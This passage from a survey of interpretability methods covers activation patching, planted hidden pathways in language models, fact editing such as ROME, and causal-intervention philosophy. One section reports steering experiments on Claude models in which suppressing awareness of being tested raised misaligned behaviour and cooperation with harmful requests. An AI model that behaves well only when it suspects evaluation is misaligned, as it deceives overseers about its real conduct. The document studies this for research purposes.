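The patch changes the answer to A in both cases. In the first, it works entirely through unit 3, which is zero on every natural state. In the second, it works through unit 1, which also responds to a natural class A state. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both cases as successes for the same mechanism.

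Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. In the first case this switches unit 3 off and the answer returns to B, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the change. But a mixture of natural states need not be a natural state. The nearest mixture here is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A states, and the network assigns even that average to B. The same correction undoes the second patch, which had worked through a natural unit.

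A hidden pathway can also leave the answer unchanged in the contexts a researcher tests but change it in others. In an extension of the example, unit 3 also adds to the score of a third class, C. The patched network still answers A in most contexts, but it answers C when another signal for C is moderately strong, though too weak to produce that answer without the patch. Grant and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the divergence they introduce and to test interventions in varied contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), for example, does both.

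### Why the harm depends on the claim

Whether a divergence matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The first patch in the table is good evidence that adding this vector can make the network answer A, but poor evidence that the network normally reaches A in the same way. Someone who only wants to control the output may not care.

Even a harmless divergence can undermine a narrower claim. If W = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), adding v changes both terms but leaves their sum unchanged. Conclusions about the sum are therefore safe, but not conclusions about how much each term contributes. A researcher might also add v on purpose, to check that the network ignores it. For this reason, Grant and colleagues argue that no list of harmless divergences can hold for every claim.

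### Training interventions to stay close to natural states

Their remedy is to change how DAS learns its directions. Suppose a patch is meant to leave one variable at the value u and another at w. The researcher collects natural activations from inputs that really have these values and averages them to get a target, t. Training then adds a penalty for the distance between the patched activation p and this target:

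penalty = ½‖p − t‖² − ½ cos(p, t)

With a small weight on the penalty, divergence fell in a 7-billion-parameter model while the interventions stayed accurate. The researchers also tried applying the penalty only along the directions that carry the variables. On artificial data with ten classes, training on this penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance along those directions to 0.007, from 0.032 with ordinary DAS, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. When they trained directions on one group of classes and tested them on another, the penalty improved accuracy. Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy on the new classes.

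The penalty treats all divergence alike, so it also removes harmless divergence. A small remaining divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The penalty also requires natural examples with the right combination of values, which were so rare in the language model's dataset that the researchers had to generate them. Its target is an average, and in the toy network above, the average of class A was not in class A. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) instead uses a diffusion model trained on natural activations to move altered activations back into the natural range.

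### Planting pathways that ordinary prompts never activate

Grant and colleagues left open how to tell pernicious divergence from harmless divergence. In a real network, nobody knows which successful interventions used the natural mechanism, so a test for telling them apart can't be checked against known answers. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

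They used two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit measures the activation x along a direction u at a layer after the intervention, and responds only above a threshold b:

unit = max(0, u · x − b)

Each experiment had 24 planted units of one of four kinds. A unit's threshold is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any prompt in the benchmark, so the unit is zero on all of these prompts and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes the activation along u past the threshold switches the unit on. Natural activations vary a lot along half of the directions and hardly vary along the other half.

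| Kind of pathway | Where the planted signal goes | What is unnatural when it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units that write directly towards an answer | Units that are normally always off |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | A value outside the neuron's usual range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Values outside their usual ranges |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each limited to its usual range | Only the combination of values |

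Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches of various strengths and several forms of DAS. After each one, they switched the planted units off and ran the model again. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it had produced the intended answer and the answer changed back in this second run.

### Distance from natural states is a poor guide

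In Liu and Chen's tests, an altered activation's distance from natural ones did not reliably distinguish wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model on the pronoun task, and never exceeded 0.62 on either task.

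Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the answer, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. When they included unsuccessful interventions, the distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at finding interventions whose output came mainly from a planted pathway, but researchers base their conclusions on the successful ones.

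Distance also doesn't show whether later layers will ignore a change or respond to it. In a small artificial network, a distance threshold that caught 90 per cent of the pernicious cases also flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports Gurnee's earlier finding that, in GPT-2, an autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation disturbed the predictions more than a random vector at the same distance from that activation.

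More elaborate measures were inconsistent. The Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where natural activations vary little, scored between 0.28 and 0.82. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) combines this distance with the size of the effect and labels an unnatural patch pernicious if its effect is large. But patches that change the answer usually have a large effect whichever mechanism produced it, so the label depends mostly on the distance. Grant and colleagues proposed adding the unnatural part of a patched activation to natural activations and checking whether the output changes. This test scored between 0.23 and 0.87.

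Artificial activations can also match natural ones on simple statistics and still affect later layers differently. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, generated activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, the only statistics the Mahalanobis distance uses. The next layers tended to shorten the artificial activations and lengthen the natural ones. At the best layer, this change in length separated the two kinds with a score of at least 0.965 in each of three models.

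### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test therefore examines what happens after the intervention:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer it produces.
3. Run it again, forcing each of these neurons to stay within its natural range for that answer, one layer after another.
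4. Measure how much of the logit difference in favour of the answer disappears, and divide by the typical logit difference on natural prompts.

If an intervention gives an answer a lead of 4 and clamping reduces that lead to 1, the difference is 3. Dividing by a typical lead of 3 gives a result of (4 − 1)/3 = 1. The result is zero if the divergence has no effect on later computation. The test requires natural prompts for each answer, but it can be run without knowing the correct mechanism.

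The table shows how well each measure separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed pathways.

| Task and model | Nearest natural activation, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun, GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pronoun, Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
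| Pronoun, Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pronoun, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Agreement, Pythia-1.4B | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Agreement, Pythia-6.9B | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Agreement, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores on visible pathways are less impressive than they look, because clamping a silent unit to its natural range of zero switches it off, which is almost the same operation that defines a wrong-mechanism success. Liu and Chen therefore treat these results as a sanity check. Individual results also varied. When they repeated one GPT-2 experiment on another graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

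The in-range pathways are the harder test, because every neuron has a value it could take on a natural prompt. Grant and colleagues give an example of how such values can still form an unnatural combination. Suppose the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ always equals h₂ naturally, so only h₃ and h₄ determine the output. The states (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, −1, −1) give outputs of 1 and −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which also has an output of −1. A successful patch should produce this output, and every value is within its range, but the change came from a mismatch between h₁ and h₂ that never occurs naturally.

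To detect unnatural combinations, Liu and Chen projected each layer's neuron activations onto a flat approximation of the 30 nearest natural ones before clamping. This raised the in-range scores in the three larger models, but the score for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B was still no better than chance. Only six of the 24 experiments in that group had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score. Liu and Chen regard the in-range case as unsolved.

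### Optimised directions and hidden pathways

DAS readily found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with visible pathways, those pathways accounted for more than half of the lead in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes. On the agreement task, the share of such successes was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2, which has a strong natural signal for that task, but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures don't measure how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models, because the planted pathways were designed to have large effects.

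In GPT-2, they also penalised DAS when later neuron activations moved away from the natural ones for the intended answer. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, the share of successes that came mainly from the pathways fell from at least 98 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty worked much less well when DAS could not use the directions that carry the natural signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes still came mainly from the planted pathways.

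### How often this happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways, and added the indirect object task in some of them. They flagged an intervention if clamping removed more than one typical lead. For whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and DAS, they flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions in any model and task.

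They also tried to provoke failures by barring DAS from the direction it would normally choose and from the directions along which natural activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one of these high-variance directions excluded, DAS still succeeded on 24 to 33 per cent of examples, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes was flagged, which suggests that the natural signal is spread over many directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued in their reply to Makelov and colleagues.

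Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, the test flagged 49 of 154 successes of the restricted DAS with one high-variance direction excluded and 47 of 155 with four excluded, about 30 per cent of each. On the pronoun task it flagged 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. The flagged interventions were all at the last token, and they pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual ranges without activating dormant ones. Liu and Chen call them candidates, because clamping can cause later layers to compensate and so exaggerate how much the answer depended on the unusual values. They are also weak evidence about ordinary patching, because the search deliberately avoided the strongest natural signal.

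Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) give some further reassurance about DAS in *Pretty Linear Liars*, though only for one attribute in one model. They looked for a direction in Llama-2-7B that encodes a person's birth year. Natural activations hardly varied along the direction found by ordinary regression, and patching along it had almost no effect. DAS found a direction with much more natural variation, whereas a dormant direction would have had almost none. The DAS direction was also close to one from a regularised regression, although the researchers had chosen the strength of the regularisation by how well patching along the resulting direction worked.

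The clamping test could have missed a lot. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used in-range pathways. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are therefore good evidence against neurons being pushed outside their ranges, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of ordinary values. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and only every second layer in the two largest models. It would miss a hidden pathway through attention, which Tanyel and Ayvaz found accounts for much of the excess effect of learned directions.

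## Editing and steering as evidence of where a behaviour is produced

Researchers often defend a claim about where a network produces a behaviour by altering the part that seems responsible, and they treat the claim as confirmed if the behaviour changes as expected. The alteration may be an *edit*, which permanently changes the weights, or *steering*, which adds a direction to the activations or suppresses one while the network runs. Liu and Chen's planted pathways are a reason to doubt this inference, because an intervention can produce the intended answer through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

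### The claim that middle layers store facts

In 2022, Meng and colleagues argued that GPT models store facts in their early and middle MLP layers and retrieve them at the last token of the subject. They supported this with causal tracing and with edits. Their editing method, ROME, changed the weights of one such layer so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

ROME treats an MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory. The neurons produce a vector k for the subject, called the key, and the matrix turns it into a value, Wk, which goes into the residual stream. ROME searches for a value t that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix to

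W′ = W + (t − Wk)aᵀ

ROME sets the vector a so that a · k = 1 and a · k′ is small for the keys k′ of other subjects. For the edited subject, W′k = Wk + (t − Wk) = t. The edit is *rank-one* because it changes the output by a multiple of the same vector for every input.

The edited matrix returns t regardless of what W contained before. Even if W had stored nothing about the Eiffel Tower, the edit would work just as well, as long as later layers respond to t. The edit's success therefore shows that this layer can supply a new answer, but not whether it supplied the old one.

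### Comparing location and edit success fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing across layers using averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them for each fact separately. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME and a related method normally edit layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts seemed to be stored outside that range, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

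They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, for example "Sweden" as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.875, because it achieves 0.7 of a possible 0.8 increase. If editing works by replacing the stored fact, the score should be higher at layers where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing results and the scores was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

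These percentages partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other editing problems, and several of these left more room for scores to vary.

| Editing problem | Input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Ordinary prompt | Raise the probability of "Sweden" |
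| Tracing reversal | Ordinary prompt | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noised |
| Fact erasure | Ordinary prompt | Lower the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact amplification | Ordinary prompt | Raise the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact forcing | Prompt with a noised subject | Raise the probability of "Spain" |

Across these combinations, the choice of layer alone explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points. Facts were hardly easier to erase at the layers where tracing had located them. Editing five neighbouring layers, to match the five that tracing restored together, did not make tracing a better predictor. Tracing was most clearly related to editing success in fact forcing, which uses the same noised input. Tracing may therefore partly measure how the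 model responds to noise, which would agree with Zhang and Nanda's finding that noise disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove.

A missing correlation could mean that edits are poor evidence of where facts are stored, or that tracing locates facts badly. Hase and colleagues got similar results when they located facts by zeroing activations instead, and in a second model and dataset, so the problem is not specific to one form of tracing. They conclude that the methods answer different questions. Tracing tests where the activations carry a fact during a run, while editing tests where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. They do not dismiss tracing, which had drawn attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

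### How an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the residual stream gathers at other layers. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This puzzled them, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

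Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism, based on the misleading directions they found by patching. Patching an MLP's neurons along a direction v adds some multiple c of v to their activation, h, so the MLP's output changes by cWv. The rank-one edit

W′ = W + c(Wv)aᵀ, with a · h = 1

changes the output for that input by exactly the same amount. If the patch works by activating a dormant pathway, so does the edit, and the weights need not have contained the fact. Wu and colleagues' objection that these factual directions were overfitted hardly affects this account of editing, since an edit also has to change just one answer.

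An edit's wider effects give some further evidence of where a behaviour is produced. Makelov and colleagues cite findings that editing one fact often fails to change the answers to logically related questions. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, for instance, a visitor would need to travel to Italy. If the edit had replaced a record that the model uses for all such questions, those answers should change too. But the failure does not prove that the edit was in the wrong place, because a model may store related facts separately.

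### Random heads as a control

A more direct test is to look for equally good edits elsewhere. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. The study started from an existing method, inference-time intervention. This method trains a probe on each head to distinguish true from false answers, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds to each the difference between its average activations on true and false answers. The test questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

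Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads gave a significantly better score on a measure that combines truthfulness with informativeness, and editing the random sets often had no noticeable effect. But the method chooses both the heads and the directions from the same activations. A head with an inaccurate probe also gets a noisy direction, so an edit there may fail because of the direction rather than the choice of head.

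They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Training raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones, and the edit added the following to the residual stream after a layer's attention heads:

(a · o) × Wb

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, W is the matrix that writes them into the stream, and b is zero except at the chosen heads. The vector b determines what the edit writes, and a · o sets its strength for each token.

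Trained edits at the 16 selected heads did about as well as training every layer's attention output, but trained edits at random heads were often just as effective. The success of the selected heads is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that truthfulness is located there. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them, none of which had an accurate probe, matched training across all the layers.

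These last edits were less local than "single head" suggests. Only b is confined to the chosen head. The strength, a · o, can depend on every head in the layer, so an edit that writes through one head may use information about truthfulness from the other 31. The original claim still lacks support, because the heads that worked were not those the probes had selected.

The experiment does not show that all heads work equally well. Nineteen of the 24 heads fell short, although better training might have improved some of them. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads would work alone (95 per cent interval about 70 to 430). The selected heads also kept a small advantage when the model only had to rank given answers instead of writing its own. Wang and Veitch allow that these heads may have a special role in what the model "knows", even if they have none in controlling what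 it writes.

A trained edit can insert behaviour that the network would never produce at the edited location. One could object that this makes it too powerful to be a fair test, but it also means that the edit's success at the selected heads could not confirm their role. The simpler edit stays closer to the network's natural activations. Its advantage at the selected heads shows that a difference between true and false answers is easier to read and exploit there, but not that those heads make the model truthful.

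### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Steering raises a similar problem about what an intervention changes. If v is a direction of length 1 and h an activation, a researcher can push the activation against v or remove its component along v:

h′ = h − αv

h′ = h − (v · h)v

AI companies have used steering to check their own safety tests. A language model can often recognise a test, and if it behaves well only for that reason, the results are weak evidence of how it behaves in use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on tests of its new model, describes experiments that suppress internal representations linked to this recognition. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the suppression sometimes increased misaligned responses, and *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports one increase from 0 to 8 per cent.

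Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, using an automated audit that put the model through simulated situations with and without the suppression. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes the company's finding of "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". The model cooperated more often with harmful requests from users and harmful instructions from operators, while other evaluations changed little. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in an April 2026 card, hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness* reports the same pattern, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

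The obvious reading is that Opus 4.6 behaves better when it suspects a test, so the ordinary audit underestimates how often it would assist misuse in real use. Anthropic gives this reading but also suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, since a request that looks like a trap also looks like an attempt at harm. Real misuse would then raise the same suspicion, and the ordinary audit would be accurate.

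Steering with random directions of the same length is a useful control, because a large enough push in any direction can impair a model's judgement. But this control cannot distinguish between Anthropic's two explanations. The table shows what each one predicts.

| What the suppression removes | Random direction, in a test | Suppression, with misuse that does not look like a test |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour reserved for tests | Little change | Little change |
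| A suspicion that also identifies misuse | Little change | More cooperation with misuse |
| General competence | More cooperation with misuse | More cooperation with misuse |

The last column would distinguish between the first two explanations, and Zvi says that testing Anthropic's alternative should not be very hard. The experiment would have to remove only the component along v, because subtracting a fixed amount of v would also change activations that contain no sign of a test, which could affect the answer for a different reason.

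The direction may also represent more than one concept. Researchers commonly compute such directions by taking the difference of averages between two sets of texts, and the texts about tests may also differ from the other set in how artificial or threatening they are. A random direction would not control for this, because it is unlikely to represent any of these concepts strongly. A better control would be a direction for artificiality or threat, computed in the same way from texts that do not involve tests.

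Zvi reports that steering Opus 4.6 to suppress its awareness of being tested made it mention the possibility of a test less often, but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. The small change in behaviour could therefore be less than removing the awareness completely would produce. It could also come from something else that the steering direction represents.

The effect of suppression also differs between models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) used linear probes to find activations related to test awareness in several open-weight models, then strengthened or suppressed them. It found that suppressing test awareness made some models safer and others more willing to comply with harmful requests. A result for one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, even when the steering directions have the same label.

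A different approach reads internal states without changing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a second network that translates activations into sentences. In some conversations, the translations indicated that the model thought it was being tested on whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. In others, it seemed to recognise a test and behaved well. The model can therefore recognise a test without behaving well, so how often it recognises tests does not show how that recognition affects its behaviour.

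In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An automated judge found that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, but it inferred the influence from translated activations. Steering at least compares behaviour with and without an intervention, although there are doubts about what the intervention removes.

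### From control to location

Wang and Veitch point out that the "location" of a behaviour can mean anything from a place where some edit changes the behaviour to the only place that can produce it. A successful edit establishes the weaker sense by definition. The stronger sense matters to anyone monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads, because if edits to other heads can change how truthful the model is, the watched heads may show nothing unusual when its behaviour changes.

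An intermediate claim is that the edited place normally contributes to the behaviour. Comparing edits there with equally well-trained edits at random places makes this claim easier to test. But even if edits at the chosen place work clearly better, the network may produce the behaviour there, or later layers may just be especially sensitive to changes there. In the second case, an edit could control a behaviour that is produced elsewhere.

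Steering the residual stream gives even less information about where a behaviour is produced, because any earlier component could have written the direction that controls it. To find the source, a researcher has to measure which components write along that direction on ordinary inputs and then patch them, as Makelov and colleagues did when they connected their residual stream direction to the S-inhibition heads.

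A failed edit is also weak evidence about where a behaviour is produced. The simple truthfulness edit did almost nothing at many of the randomly chosen heads where a trained edit later succeeded, so it failed because of the choice of edit, not because of what those heads could do.

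## Which interventions count as legitimate tests

Steering or editing a network can change its output without testing the intended claim. Philosophers of causation have tried to define what counts as a proper test.

### Woodward's conditions and fat hands

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward defined causes by what would happen under an ideal intervention. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether X causes Y. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, set out his four conditions for an intervention I on X:

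1. I causes X.
2. I overrides everything else that normally causes X.
3. I affects Y only through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that bypasses X.

Few animal experiments clearly meet the third condition, that the intervention affects the outcome only through its target, because a drug can leak into neighbouring tissue. Setting an activation in a running network meets all four conditions. The program overwrites whatever the earlier layers computed, and the new value can affect the output only through the later layers that use it. If the new value is zero or comes from a random input, it does not depend on the sentence being processed. Although a value from a matched sentence does depend on it, the researcher can run the network on the same sentence with and without the intervention, so that every other cause starts out the same.

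Most claims about networks concern what information an activation carries. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" for both the *vehicle*, the internal activity that carries information, and the *content*, what that information is about. Setting an activation is a precise intervention on a vehicle, but one vehicle can carry several contents.

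The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small carry both a position signal and a name signal. Wang and colleagues model the logit difference as 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T, where P (position) and T (name) are 1 normally and −1 when reversed. By this formula, patching in outputs from a sentence that reverses both signals lowers the logit difference from 3.30 to −3.30, a drop of 6.60. Reversing only the position signal would lower it by 4.62. A researcher who attributed the whole drop to position would therefore overstate its effect by 43 per cent, even though the patch set the heads' outputs exactly as intended.

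That patch is *fat-handed* with respect to position. Baumgartner and Gebharter, following Richard Scheines (2005), define a fat-handed intervention as one that affects the outcome along two or more causal paths. Wang and colleagues avoided the error by reversing each signal separately. This was possible because position and name vary independently in their sentences, but signals cannot always be separated this way. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, a method that learns from those changes cannot recover either one separately.

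Even a perfectly selective intervention does not establish what an activation represents. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* lists three requirements for an activation to represent something: it must carry information about that thing, influence behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and be able to misrepresent that thing. Overwriting the activation tests only its influence on behaviour.

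### Changing a whole without changing its parts

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed that a part belongs to the mechanism of a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. He called this test *mutual manipulability*. For example, a mimosa folds its leaves when touched because potassium ions leave certain cells and the pressure in those cells drops. Blocking the ions' exit stops the folding, and touching the plant makes the ions leave. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they ablate a head and record how its activity changes with the prompt.

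Baumgartner and Gebharter object that the second half of the test is impossible under Woodward's conditions. The folding cannot change unless something in the cells changes too, so whatever changes the folding must also change the cells. It cannot do so through the folding, because a whole does not cause its own parts. This violates the third condition, so neither touching the plant nor anything else can count as an intervention on the folding. If something must pass the test to be part of a mechanism, then mechanisms have no parts.

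Woodward amended his conditions in 2011 to exempt wholes and their parts, but Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the amended theory makes wholes and parts cause each other. They would also require that a change in a cause can come before the change in its effect. This removes the contradiction, but the experiments then cannot distinguish a part of the folding from a side effect of the touch. They therefore treat fat-handedness as evidence. If every known way of changing the folding also changes the cells, the best explanation is that the cells' activity is part of the folding, though a single exception would overturn this conclusion.

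In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) reply that nobody needs to intervene on a whole. Touching the plant starts the process, and researchers then observe its middle and end. A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the start and the end. They also point out that Craver offered his test as a sufficient condition for being a part, not a necessary one. Their main example is a worm that backs away when someone taps its head.

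| Experiment | Worm | Name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Block the part and start the process | Silence a touch neuron, tap the head and see whether the worm backs away | Put the head's output on an ABC sentence into a clean run: the logit difference falls by 0.294 |
| Stimulate the part alone | Excite the neuron without a tap | Put the head's clean output into an ABC run: the logit difference rises by 2.575 |
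| Start the process and record the part | Tap the head and see whether the neuron fires | Run a clean sentence: the name movers place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name |

The reply works well for a transformer because its layers run in a fixed order. Craver and colleagues add a *matching* condition, which requires the activity researchers force on a part to be of the same kind as the activity they record, and in an overlapping range. For example, a tap makes the worm's neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but this does not mean that taps kill neurons.

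These experiments can still miss parts of a mechanism. Removing one kidney, for example, has little effect because the other takes over, a problem similar to overdetermination. The experiments can also miss a part that is necessary but barely changes while the system works, such as the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.

Craver and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of fat-handedness, one of which is harmless. Changing a learned direction in activation space necessarily changes some of the neurons that make it up, but those neurons are not a rival cause. Because nobody can change a direction while holding every neuron fixed, a researcher has to describe the activation in one set of coordinates at a time. The other kind, such as changing position and name together, is a problem because the two are separate causes of the answer.

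### Only states that ordinary inputs produce

Woodward's conditions do not limit which value an intervention may set. Setting a component's activation to zero, to its value on another sentence, or to a million would all meet them. On the most cautious view, researchers should use only states that ordinary inputs produce.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, comes close to this standard. The researcher hypothesizes which properties of the input each part of the network depends on, then replaces each part's activation with its value on another input, chosen at random from those that share these properties. For example, if a name mover's output supposedly depends only on which name occurs once, its value on a sentence where "Mary" occurs once can be replaced with its value on any other such sentence. Parts that supposedly play no role get values from random inputs.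 If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

The best argument for this standard is that training shaped the network's responses only to states that occurred in training. Its response to any other state may be an accident unrelated to how it normally works. Millière and Buckner similarly require that researchers be able to rule out the possibility that behaviour changed merely because of a departure from the training data.

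Taken literally, a requirement that interventions keep the network in naturally occurring states would exclude almost all of them. Even patching one head can create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, and causal scrubbing combines activations from many inputs in a single run. Only changing the input guarantees that the whole network is in a natural state, so in practice researchers can require each activation to occur naturally, but not the combination.

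Ordinary states may also be too few to show which of two explanations is right. Jørgensen, in *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a model with two inputs, X1 and X2, that are always equal. The model copies X1 to an intermediate variable, X3, and then to the output. X2 has no effect on the output. Someone proposes that the model copies X2 instead.

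| X1, X2 | Occurs? | Actual output | Output if the model copied X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | No | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | No | 0 | 1 |

The false explanation is right for every input that occurs. Interventions on X3 don't rule it out either, because both explanations predict that the output will equal whatever value X3 is given. Jørgensen raises the puzzle for the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), which treats an algorithm as a faithful simplification of a network if interventions on the two give matching results.

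A reader suggested adding the condition that X1 equals X2 to the explanation. Jørgensen answered that the explanation's predictions would then be correct, but it would not be a good account of the mechanism because it would still have the wrong input as the cause.

Causal scrubbing can expose the error if it treats X1 and X2 as separate parts. It would then replace the supposedly irrelevant X1 with its value from a random input, which would differ from X2 half the time and make the output wrong. But this test works only by combining values of X1 and X2 that never occur together.

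The indirect object task contains a similar coincidence. In Wang and colleagues' templates, the indirect object is always the name that occurs once, so we cannot tell from these sentences which property the model uses. The researchers separated the two properties by adding a sentence about Mary. The added sentence was outside the templates but still ordinary English, so the puzzle is less serious if "ordinary" covers all natural text. It remains for any two properties that coincide throughout natural text.

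### Any state, or the states that the claim concerns

The most permissive standard allows interventions to produce any state, because the network's response to a state is a fact about the network. Joshi and colleagues support this with an analogy. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. The input pair (1, 0) likewise reveals a hidden difference in Jørgensen's puzzle. Knowing a mechanism should also help predict what happens in new conditions. Someone who has discovered that a network adds its inputs can predict its output for numbers nobody has tried. Wu and colleagues defend "latent causal structure" on similar grounds in their reply to Makelov and colleagues.

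A fact about the network may have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. Extreme stimulation reveals something true about the worm's neuron, but not how the worm backs away from a tap. A researcher who can choose any state can also search until one gives the desired answer. Makelov and colleagues did this even with random weights.

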